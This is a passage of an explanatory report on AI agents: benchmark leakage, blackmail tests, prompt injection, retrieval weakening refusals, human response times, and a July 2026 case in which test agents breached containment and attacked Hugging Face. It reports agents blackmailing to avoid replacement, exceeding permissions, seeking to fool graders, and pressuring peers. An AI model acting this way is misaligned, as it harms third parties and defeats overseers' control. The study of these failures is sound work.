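where the sum runs over everything it might retrieve. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel in 2% of runs when it reads the hotel's own site and in 20% when it reads an outdated listing. If the outdated listing comes up in one search out of ten, the agent fails 3.8% of the time. If the search engine reorders its results and the listing comes up in half of all searches, the agent fails 11% of the time. (The figures are invented.) A laboratory can measure P(failure | r) by saving some pages and showing the agent the same ones each time. P(r) depends on the rest of the world, and a forecast made before the reordering would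 have been wrong by a factor of nearly three.

### Finding the answers to a test

Developers compare agents on public benchmarks, whose questions and answers are often on the web. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent that can search during a test may find a page with the question and its answer, and copy the answer instead of working it out.

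Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured how often this happens on six sets of medical questions. They mainly used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and visited pages they could inspect. The agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and to about 1% of those in the newer MedXpertQA.

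Once the agent found a leaked answer, it usually adopted it. On MedMCQA, its provisional answer was right 19% of the time when it found the leak and 79% of the time one step later. Steps without a provisional answer counted as wrong, which exaggerates the jump. Overall scores rose much less. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test. Even that may be too high, because the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which are worth 2 percentage points. The comparison also assumes that the questions with and without leaks were equally hard.

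Commercial agents find leaked answers too. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from a US medical licensing test. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have helped it much. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the same 100 questions. But its leakage rate was 78% on a different benchmark built from PubMed articles, so restricting an agent to curated sources doesn't prevent leaks when the test is drawn from those sources.

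Two of Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, correct scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark that asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Anthropic lowered the score of a team of Claude Opus 4.6 agents from 86.81% to 86.57% after better detection flagged 11 unintended solutions. When it blocked the leaks and reran those 11 problems, the agents still solved eight. Anthropic lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 82.62% to 82.07% for the same reason, and the agents solved only five of the 11 flagged problems on the rerun.

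These are small errors in measures of ability. A safety test is easier to invalidate, because an agent that recognises it may behave well only during the test. An agent that searches for an odd phrase in its task could find the paper that describes the test and the behaviour the testers hope to see. The score corrections don't measure how often this happens, and testers can't remove the affected runs without knowing which ones they were.

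New tests don't stay clean for long either. Wang and colleagues found leaks from recent benchmarks, mainly through publications about language models, data-hosting sites and forums. An agent that posts its work in public could add to the supply, and a later agent could find it through an ordinary search. The two would then have influenced each other without ever exchanging a message. (What agents find can also be wrong, and a published paper about their grader misled the agents in the July 2026 breach, which a later section covers.)

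### Facts about people

In 2025, Anthropic tested what AI agents do when company email gives them leverage over someone. The agent learned that a fictional engineer was about to take it offline and replace it, and that the engineer was having an affair. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes tests of 16 models from several developers, in scenarios that also included corporate espionage. Fortune (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The models often acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical but did it anyway.

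The agent found the fact it used for blackmail in its inbox, not in its weights or instructions, so a tester who gave it an empty inbox could not have observed the blackmail. But the blackmail rates come from a scenario that combined a threat to the agent, a damaging secret and a way to use it, and they don't show how often that combination occurs in real offices. In the most extreme scenario, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", an agent could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

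Newer Claude models, starting with Claude Haiku 4.5, have stopped resorting to blackmail in these tests, according to The Jerusalem Post. But Kutasov and colleagues warn that such results can be falsely reassuring. They give the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reached a rate near zero after training on similar made-up scenarios but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in very different situations.

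In a follow-up to the 2025 study, Anthropic tested agents in a wider range of simulated workplaces and found them altering records, hiding a change to a program and mislabelling transcripts. The researchers were searching for failures, so these cases don't show how common such behaviour is. They do show that agents with access to a company's affairs can still misbehave, even though blackmail has stopped in one test.

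Knowing more about a person can also stop an agent from doing harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screens, on tasks that were harmful only because of a fact about the person affected. In an invented example, an agent is told to cancel a phone line, but an email elsewhere on the system shows that a patient's alarm depends on that line. When the fact was in an email that the agent didn't need to open, one DeepSeek model with its reasoning mode on opened the email in 48% of runs. It caused the harm in 14% of those runs, compared with 88% of the runs in which it didn't open the email.

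By the formula above, this agent does harm about 52% of the time, and making it always read the email should reduce that to 14%. The real rate would probably be much higher. When *SEAM* put the fact on a page that agents had to pass through, DeepSeek agents received the page in every run and still did the harm in 39% to 87% of them, depending on the page. An agent that chooses to open an extra email may already be careful, and that care may account for much of the low rate.

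The agents refused when someone stated the harm outright, but they often failed to act on it when they had to infer it from what was on the screen. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will consider a customer's circumstances just because it has opened files that describe them.

### When an agent takes text as an instruction

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved pages as one long piece of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and training teaches the model to weight them differently. But nothing in the model strictly separates instructions from information the way an ordinary program separates its code from the documents it opens.

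Prompt injection exploits this. Someone puts an instruction into a page, email or file that an agent is likely to read, and the agent carries it out as if its user had asked. The attacker needs no access to the agent itself. According to an essay from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, attackers are likely to use the method to extract sensitive information from agents that deal with one another.

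Developers usually measure resistance as the share of attempts that succeed, but such a rate means little without the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability q and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success (q = 1%), a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Cutting q to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, however. Repeating a text that the model reliably ignores achieves nothing, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. Prompt injection is harder to forecast than an accident because attackers adapt to the defences.

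Agents can also obey the wrong person without any hidden text. In a case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails. The agents complied with most requests that didn't look harmful, even when the requests had no clear reason and did nothing for the owner. A case study can't show how often agents fail this way, but this one suggests that a filter for suspicious wording would miss many unauthorized requests, since these looked innocent.

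It is safer to limit what the agent can do after it reads text from strangers. If it can read incoming mail but needs a person's approval to send files or spend money, an injected order can do little without that approval. Das and colleagues' advice about inherited notes also applies here, because checking whether the current task justifies an action works the same way wherever the instruction came from.

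### Noticing a source that lies

Retrieved text can also do damage by being false, even when it contains no instructions. Anthropic tested whether Claude models notice false information. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it knew only through reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. The scouts' reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable.

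Anthropic compared the agents with two simple strategies: giving every scout's reports equal weight, and ignoring a scout's reports as soon as contradictions with two other scouts had exposed it. As the liar lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the liar, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

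This is fairly encouraging for newer models, although detection was easier in the test than it often is on the web. Four scouts who observe the same route independently can check one another, but ten web pages may all have copied one mistaken article. An agent that counts those pages as ten independent sources will become more confident in the same error.

Anthropic points out that making agents suspicious of everyone would cause the opposite mistake of dismissing a lone source that happened to be right. It concludes that all the models it tested have the knowledge that sources have their own interests, but tend not to use it without prompting. A reminder to compare sources might therefore help, though the scout test didn't include one.

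### Why retrieval can weaken refusals

A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat and then agree to it after looking something up, even if nobody has tampered with the pages. This effect is known as "safety devolution". *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested five small or inexpensive models with no retrieval, with access to Wikipedia and with access to the open web.

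On one of two tests of harmful requests, Llama 3.2 refused 82% of the time without retrieval, 65% with Wikipedia and 61% or 62% with the web, depending on the agent software. GPT-4o-mini refused 75% of the time without retrieval, 68% with Wikipedia and 57% or 63% with the web. Most of the change came with the first retrieved document. Adding more documents or improving the search made little difference. On 250 harmless requests, access to the web had no significant effect on Llama's safety score.

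Yu and colleagues also told the agents to consider ethical and legal problems before searching and to check their answers afterwards. They conclude that such reminders don't reliably restore refusals, but their figures are more mixed. With the reminder, the refusal rate of one of the Llama web agents returned to 82%, the same as the model's rate without retrieval.

A chatbot given web access gets a tool, instructions for using the tool, and new text in its context, all at once. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated some of these changes in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*. They paired 320 harmful requests with real web pages and saved the pages so that eight open models all read the same text. GPT-4o then scored each answer from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

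| What the model received along with the harmful request | Mean harm score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.80 |
| An unrelated page, fetched with a tool | 1.72 |
| A page on the subject that argued or warned against the harmful act, fetched with a tool | 2.25 |
| A page on the subject that directly enabled the act, fetched with a tool | 2.91 |
| Pages on the subject of all kinds, fetched with a tool | 2.66 |
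| The same pages, pasted in without a tool | 2.47 |
| The same pages, fetched before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |

Most of the increase came from having text on the subject in the context, and fetching it with a tool added a smaller amount. Pages unrelated to the request caused no increase. Even a page of safety warnings made the average model more compliant than no page. Nawal and colleagues traced some of the harmful answers and found that their details were often missing from the warning page. It seems that the page brought up the subject and the model supplied the details from its training. When the researchers masked words specific to the subject, the models went back to refusing.

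A filter that blocks dangerous websites will therefore miss much of the problem. The filter Nawal and colleagues tried left 75% of the pages unflagged. Asking the agent to fetch the page before it sees the harmful request helped somewhat, but a real user would rarely make the requests in that order.

The effect is much weaker in some commercial models. Warning pages raised the harm score by 0.07 to 0.09 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet, compared with 0.39 and 0.61 for two Gemini Flash models. The result shows that strong safety training can nearly remove the effect, but all of these models are now old, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in today's leading models.

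Tools can make models refuse fewer harmful requests even when there is no retrieved page. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight open models the same harmful requests in several forms. Refusal rates changed little when a system prompt encouraged the model to act as an agent, but fell substantially when the model was shown a tool that could carry out the request, even if the instructions said to reply in words. Llama 3.1 8B refused 94% of requests in ordinary conversation, 40% to 55% when shown the tool, and 10% when told to use it. Gemma 4 12B, the most stable of the eight, refused 94%, 85% to 87%, and 78% in the same conditions.

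When the models had a tool available, Rodríguez and colleagues could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones by looking at the models' internal activity, but the models needed a much stronger signal of harm to refuse than they did without one. *SEAM*, which observed what agents did on screen, found a similar gap between recognising harm and acting on it.

The tools that Rodríguez and colleagues supplied could complete a harmful request. The models also used a tool to fetch the unrelated pages in the table, which caused no increase, but opening a web page about something else doesn't bring a harmful request any closer to completion. A tester who checks refusals in a chat window is therefore likely to get too favourable a picture of an agent with powerful tools, and a more accurate one of an agent that can only look up the weather.

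Training can reverse much of the damage. *SafeSearch* (2025) introduced a method that rewards an agent for safe searches as well as for safe and useful answers. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COMPASS*, went further and trained agents to correct themselves at the step where a search first began to go wrong. They measured the share of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests:

| | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) |
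|---|---|---|
| No search | 45.9 | 19.1 |
| Search, no extra training | 52.1 | 27.3 |
| Search, *SafeSearch* training | 20.0 | 24.8 |
| Search, *COMPASS* training | 18.0 | 14.6 |

After *COMPASS* training, both models gave fewer harmful answers with search than they had given without it before training. This comparison makes the method look more effective than it is, since the training would presumably have made the models safer without search too. But the agents also answered more ordinary questions correctly than before, so they hadn't become safer just by refusing everything. Filtering out unsafe searches worked less well, reducing the Qwen agent's rate of harmful answers only to 43.5%.

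### What looking things up improves

Developers give agents search tools because models' stored knowledge is incomplete and goes out of date. The study by Yu and colleagues that found fewer refusals also found better answers. Access to Wikipedia raised Llama's average score on questions about Wikipedia articles from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. The web agents raised its average score on general web questions from 3.30 to between 3.59 and 3.68.

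Search improved accuracy more on the medical tests. With it, Tongyi Deep Research rose from 28% to 41% on MedXpertQA and from 72% to 87% on MedMCQA. Based on the counts Wang and colleagues published, the agent correctly answered about 85% of the MedMCQA questions for which it found no leaked answer. Unless those questions were easier, most of the improvement came from research rather than leaked answers.

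Search doesn't help every agent. Until they had extra training, the two small models that Shen and colleagues studied answered slightly fewer general questions correctly with search than without it. An agent has to search for the right information and recognise it in the results, and a weak agent may do better with what it already knows.

Agents also need current information to follow rules and respect objections. In Okamoto and colleagues' purchasing task, for example, news of another company's fine could improve compliance only because the agents received it. If a customer withdraws consent by email, an agent can respect that decision only if it reads the email.

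These studies measured accuracy and compliance, not consistency over time, which is sometimes undesirable. Suppose a company changes its travel policy to forbid first-class tickets. An agent that relies on an old copy of the policy will consistently keep booking first class. If the agent looks up the policy instead, its behaviour will change on the day the rule does, and anyone who has read the new policy could have predicted the change.

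Supervisors need to distinguish this kind of change from one that nobody intended. They can do this by regularly running the same test on saved pages and on the live versions. If only the live results change, the cause is probably something the agent has read, and the page should be in its log. If both change, somebody has probably changed the model or its instructions.

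## How fast agents act and how fast people can respond

A supervisor who compares saved pages with live ones can often find out why an agent changed its behaviour, but the comparison takes time, and the agent may keep working in the meantime. Simple arithmetic shows how much it can do:

actions before anyone can intervene = N · r · T.

Here N is the number of agents, r is the number of actions each agent takes per minute, and T is the number of minutes people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and stop the agents.

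Suppose a hypothetical company runs 700 agents that each act once a minute, and its staff need 30 minutes to stop them. The agents would take 21,000 actions before they were stopped. Checking those actions afterwards, at two minutes each, would take one person about four months of full-time work. Most of the actions may be harmless, so 21,000 is an upper limit on the number of harmful ones. It also doesn't measure how serious each harmful action is.

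OpenAI adopted a rule with a similar time limit after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the monitoring software has up to 30 minutes to send the alert. Together, the two limits allow up to an hour, or 42,000 actions at the invented company, and that hour starts only when the software detects something.

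The rule that responders must pause the agents when they can't tell what is happening probably matters more than the exact number of minutes. In many organisations, responders would let the work continue until they were sure. OpenAI is also building software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

### Measured speeds

The rate r can change abruptly. In one experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about 20,500 requests per accepted job.

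A language model can't write out 30 requests a second, but it can start an ordinary program that sends them. In half an hour, one such program makes 54,000 requests, more than twice as many as all 700 agents in the invented company. An engineer who estimated r from how fast the model writes would have been wrong by a factor of a thousand or more.

Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing the system, though it expects the result to depend on the model and its instructions. Limiting how many requests the queue accepts from each agent would be simpler, and websites have used such limits for decades. A limit caps r without anyone having to notice a problem, and it works even on agents that don't cooperate.

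Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used the company's Claude Code tool against roughly 30 organisations. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work on its own. In one example, it worked for one to four hours, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

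At the peak, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected this a day later, which is a good reason to check any striking figure about the speed of AI. The company estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. These people wanted the attack to succeed, so the figures show how little human attention such work needs, but not how quickly a supervisor could have stopped it.

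### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented case of interacting programs acting faster than people could respond is the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. That afternoon, share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, mostly within minutes.

The official investigation traced the crash to a single large order in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index. A trader wanted to sell 75,000 contracts to protect against a fall in shares the firm already held. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the trader used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

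High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. At one point they traded about 27,000 contracts in roughly 15 seconds. The reselling raised the trading volume, which led the first program to sell faster.

A simplified model shows why the rule was dangerous. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, and all other trading amounts to B contracts a minute. The volume in minute t is then

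V(t) = B + 0.09 · k · V(t − 1).

If k is 1, because buyers keep what they buy, the volume settles about 10% above B. If k is 5, it settles about 80% above B. But if k is greater than about 11, then 0.09 · k is greater than 1 and the volume grows every minute without limit. The same selling rule can therefore be harmless or explosive depending on what other programs do with the contracts. (The real market was much messier, and k would not have stayed constant.)

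FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that, according to the official account, the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, more buyers appeared, and prices stabilised and began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51, by which time prices were rising.

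A five-second pause is far too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong. But in a response quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME says the pause let traders enter, change or cancel orders, which brought buyers back. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the investigators' full findings to September 30, nearly five months after the crash, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some traders were unconvinced even then. The exchange could act at once because it had decided beforehand when to pause, so nobody needed to identify the cause first.

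This is only one event, and we can't know whether prices would have recovered without the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after major news. The pause applied only to futures at one exchange, and a second shortage of buyers began at about the same time. CME later asked for similar pauses across all connected markets.

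SIPRI uses the crash as a precedent for AI agents and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. Much of that loss was on paper and disappeared the same afternoon, although anyone who had sold at the bottom lost real money. By contrast, pausing AI agents doesn't restore a deleted archive or make a leaked password secret again.

### What a pause requires

CME could pause trading because every order for the contract passed through its own computers. It could also measure the problem, since a program can check the price and the waiting orders many times a second. The pause itself did little harm because an order can usually wait five seconds.

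Agents that deal with each other over the open internet mostly lack these conditions. A patient's agent and a clinic's agent may run on different companies' models and exchange ordinary emails. No single operator can stop both, and there is no number, like a price, that people could monitor to see that the conversation is going wrong. Stopping an agent at the wrong time can also do harm. If the patient's agent has cancelled the old appointment but not yet booked a new one, pausing it could leave the patient without an appointment.

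Some AI laboratories monitor their own agents in real time, with circuit breakers that call in a person at certain thresholds. But SIPRI notes that such measures typically cover a single company's models or agents. In an incident involving agents from three companies, one company could stop its own agents while the other two companies' agents kept running.

A company that runs all its agents on its own servers is in a much better position, as is the operator of a shared marketplace or message board, who can hold messages or limit their number. Both can build something like the exchange's pause if they choose a trigger in advance and design tasks so they can safely stop halfway.

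### What financial regulators propose

Financial regulators know these mechanisms well and have started to consider whether they would work for AI agents. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden considers it unrealistic to keep a person in the loop for every action, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). If each of the 700 agents in the invented company acted once a minute and each action took two minutes to review, the company would need 1,400 reviewers working at all times. The bank is considering market-wide circuit breakers and kill switches instead.

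The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a discussion of how agents could shorten decision times so much that existing kill switches and circuit breakers struggle to keep up. Some members also asked whether a kill switch might accidentally shut down a critical function.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body that advises on financial regulation, published proposals for financial firms in June 2026. According to TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026), the board warns that risks from agents can "materialise at great speed" and that staff may not notice in time to intervene. One proposal is to require human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount.

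However, a limit on each transaction doesn't limit the total. If every agent in the invented company may spend up to $100 per transaction without approval, 21,000 transactions can cost $2.1 million in half an hour. The company would also need a cap on the agents' combined spending. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the board points banks towards using AI to monitor AI, an approach that reflects how little people can review at scale.

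In April 2026, the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* said that financial firms were not yet using agents in ways that put the whole system at risk, though the bank expected the risks to grow, perhaps rapidly. In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the bank's Financial Policy Committee, warned that trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026). Eight days later, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while, partly because of the risk of rogue agents. Traders have a stake in that forecast, but they also know how much of their work depends on personal relationships.

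### Whether speed is the main problem

The Hugging Face break-in doesn't fit well with the view that the main danger is how fast agents act. Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 automated actions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives a period of two and a half days, or about five actions a minute. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives roughly four and a half days, or about three a minute. These averages don't show any bursts or include what the agents did elsewhere. Still, both are less than 1% of the 700 a minute in the invented example. At these average rates, a response within an hour would have limited the agents to about 160 to 290 actions.

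OpenAI reports that the agents took just under 13 hours to get from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to controlling machines in several others. That is very fast for a break-in on this scale, but people would have had time to step in if they had known what was happening.

#### How fast a behaviour spreads

Information can spread between agents much faster than any one of them could discover it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that within four hours the agents developed a cheat that worked across their whole test. About 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unauthorised message board over a week.

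The intervention formula assumes that N stays the same, so it underestimates what happens when a behaviour spreads. If it starts in N₀ agents and their number doubles every d minutes, the total is

r · N₀ · (d / ln 2) · (2^(T/d) − 1).

Suppose one agent starts misbehaving, each affected agent acts once a minute, and the number of affected agents doubles every five minutes. They take about 450 actions in the first 30 minutes and about 29,500 in the first hour. Responding after an hour instead of 30 minutes therefore allows about 65 times as many actions, whereas it would allow only twice as many if the number of agents were fixed. These figures are invented, and the doubling would have to end when no new agents were left to affect. Still, a delay that is acceptable for one faulty agent may be far too long for a group of agents that share their discoveries.

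#### How long people take to understand

In the Hugging Face case, the longest delay was in recognising the problem. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, but staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. The alert that led OpenAI to the break-in came on July 19. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

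The 22 days between those two alerts are about 32,000 minutes, more than a thousand times the 30 minutes in the new rule. OpenAI would have had to slow the agents down a thousandfold to make up for a delay that long. (The agents were not active for all of it, because OpenAI suspended the tests for a short time in early July.)

WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, draws the same conclusion from OpenAI's August presentation at the Black Hat security conference. It says the presentation dispelled the idea that the attack happened at lightning speed, and calls the incident a human failure to control the agents.

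A deadline alone might not have changed the decision in June, because the staff on call had found a plausible explanation for the activity. Staff can meet a 30-minute deadline and still wrongly clear an alert. They also need to know what colleagues saw a month earlier and which behaviour counts as serious. OpenAI now plans to write down which behaviours staff must report and who may stop a test.

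#### Speed on the defenders' side

Computers can also help people notice problems sooner. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which uses AI to read agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight, but a day is much longer than the 30 minutes the rule allows. Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse data from the espionage campaign, but still needed ten days to map the campaign's full extent.

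WeLiveSecurity calls for an automated way to stop agents that misbehave, and OpenAI eventually aims to have software shut down severe cases by itself. If such software detected and stopped a problem within six seconds, the 700 agents would take 70 actions instead of 21,000.

The difficulty is false alarms. If the software checks every action and wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day at 700 actions a minute. Staff would probably switch it off within a week if each false alarm shut down the whole company, but hardly anyone would notice if each one delayed a single agent for a few seconds, as the exchange delayed its orders.

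## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI had software that could read agents' reasoning and flag trouble, but wasn't running it on its cybersecurity tests. During those tests, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a place where they could all write. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to pass a test, though most of them already had an answer that would have passed.

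OpenAI published a technical report on the case on August 26. The same day, Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, published an independent investigation with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### From the first note to the alert

On May 12, an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It guessed that an agent elsewhere might have the file, so it left a note in the service from which OpenAI's agents install software: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Its reasoning shows that it didn't expect an answer. The next day, other agents found notes like this and began adding their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything.

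By May 26, agents were using tips from these notes to reach the internet without permission. On June 26, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator rights over the software service. The next day, staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. The agents then used the service so heavily that it stopped working on July 4. OpenAI's responders found the unauthorised access, closed the route that had allowed it and switched to a fresh copy of the service, which erased the messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem.

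The tests resumed on July 7. By the next afternoon, agents were writing to one another again, using a new method. At 23:00 UTC on July 8, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted the first message on the main board, asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files.

Between July 10 and July 13, agents combined leaked login details with previously unknown software flaws to take control of parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data. Of the 533 agents that Greenblatt followed, about 20% were involved when one of them confirmed an early success, and over 90% took part at some point. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including every main coordinator of the attack. The investigators don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on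 July 13.

OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Over the next six days, agents worked their way into OpenAI's internal systems, and on July 19 they set off the alert that led to their discovery. That day, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights. They could learn from the earlier agents without running at the same time or on the same model.

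### What the investigators could see

The outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. They had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as 1.2 million entries from the board, most of them fragments of files. To see how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to its sender. They concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the activity on the board between July 7 and July 13.

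OpenAI set the dates, however, and the investigators agreed with the company to keep to seven questions. The scope excluded the earlier training runs and the later break-in at OpenAI, so outsiders must rely mostly on OpenAI's own account of causes in training. OpenAI also removed some details before publication, although the investigators say they noted every omission important to their conclusions. They couldn't run the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but nearly all the investigators' transcripts came from agents that had found the board, so the records can't show why most agents never found it.

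The investigators also left most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran the other 5% of the agents on the board. They caught their AI analysts making errors and describing misconduct too charitably, and they can't rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. The sequence of events is fairly well established because many messages and two companies' records support it, but counts of what agents were thinking are much rougher.

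### A place to write, and the mailbox

An agent in these tests has a limited budget of work, and what it has learned is normally lost when the budget runs out. Some of it survived through the board. Ten hours after the first message, a new agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and much more budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent skipped work that the founder had already done. It then became the board's chief organiser, sending roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work traceable to its orders.

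Some of the group's experiments would have been useless to a lone agent, because they required one agent to risk ruining its own task so that the others could see what happened. Agents near the end of their budgets often volunteered, and other agents pressured those that hesitated. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that its score was already lost, that the result would save hundreds of others, and that it should honour its promise. Greenblatt saw very little free-riding. The investigators think a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached several of the group's results, but the group never found what it was looking for, a general way to fool the grader.

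The board soon became hard to use because every message went into one list. By the evening of July 9, the list alone took up 14 megabytes. At 21:13 UTC, an agent made a personal mailbox, a folder where others could leave it messages. It announced the mailbox on the board, but no agent ever wrote to it.

About five hours later, a second agent ran into the same overlong list and, apparently independently of the first attempt, also made an inbox and asked others to reply there. A few minutes afterwards, it looked for the inbox of an agent with the same task in order to answer it, found none, and posted its reply in the main list as usual. The other agent wrote to the new inbox five hours later. By July 11, both agents had inboxes and were using them.

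The first clear case of copying came about eight hours after the second agent's invention. One agent made an inbox, and seven minutes later another looked at it, decided to follow the new convention and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries. The investigators counted 19,504 messages that used mailboxes by the end of July 13, though they sorted messages with automatic rules they had only partly checked.

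Unlike the arbitrary letters in the naming game, a mailbox solved a problem that every agent on the board had, which is probably why two agents invented it separately. Somebody watching the list grow could have predicted that agents would start sorting it into folders, but would have had no good way to tell that the first mailbox would fail and the second would catch on.

Agents developed other rules too, with mixed results. They could ask the group to hold off on an action, or veto one. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and then went ahead. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name, which had an unwanted effect. Within about an hour, agents began digitally signing important messages so that others could check who had sent them. By the end of the day, 19 agents had signed 429 messages, though at least one agent trusted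 a signature without checking it.

### Peers as a reason to go on

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One acknowledged this but decided to continue: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another paused because its instructions gave it no permission to harm a real company. A third agent, which also had no right to approve the attack, then wrote "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. The paused agent took this as authorisation, according to OpenAI.

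It's less clear how often peers were the deciding factor. The investigators had their AI analysts label the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and each agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to its task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
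| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents cited a benefit to their own task, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. Stated motives can understate peer influence, as they did for the finance agent in Laurmaa's study. Participation jumped from 20% to over 90% after one reported success, which suggests strong influence. The kind of influence is unclear, because the report showed the other agents both that an attack could work and that a peer was willing to carry one out.

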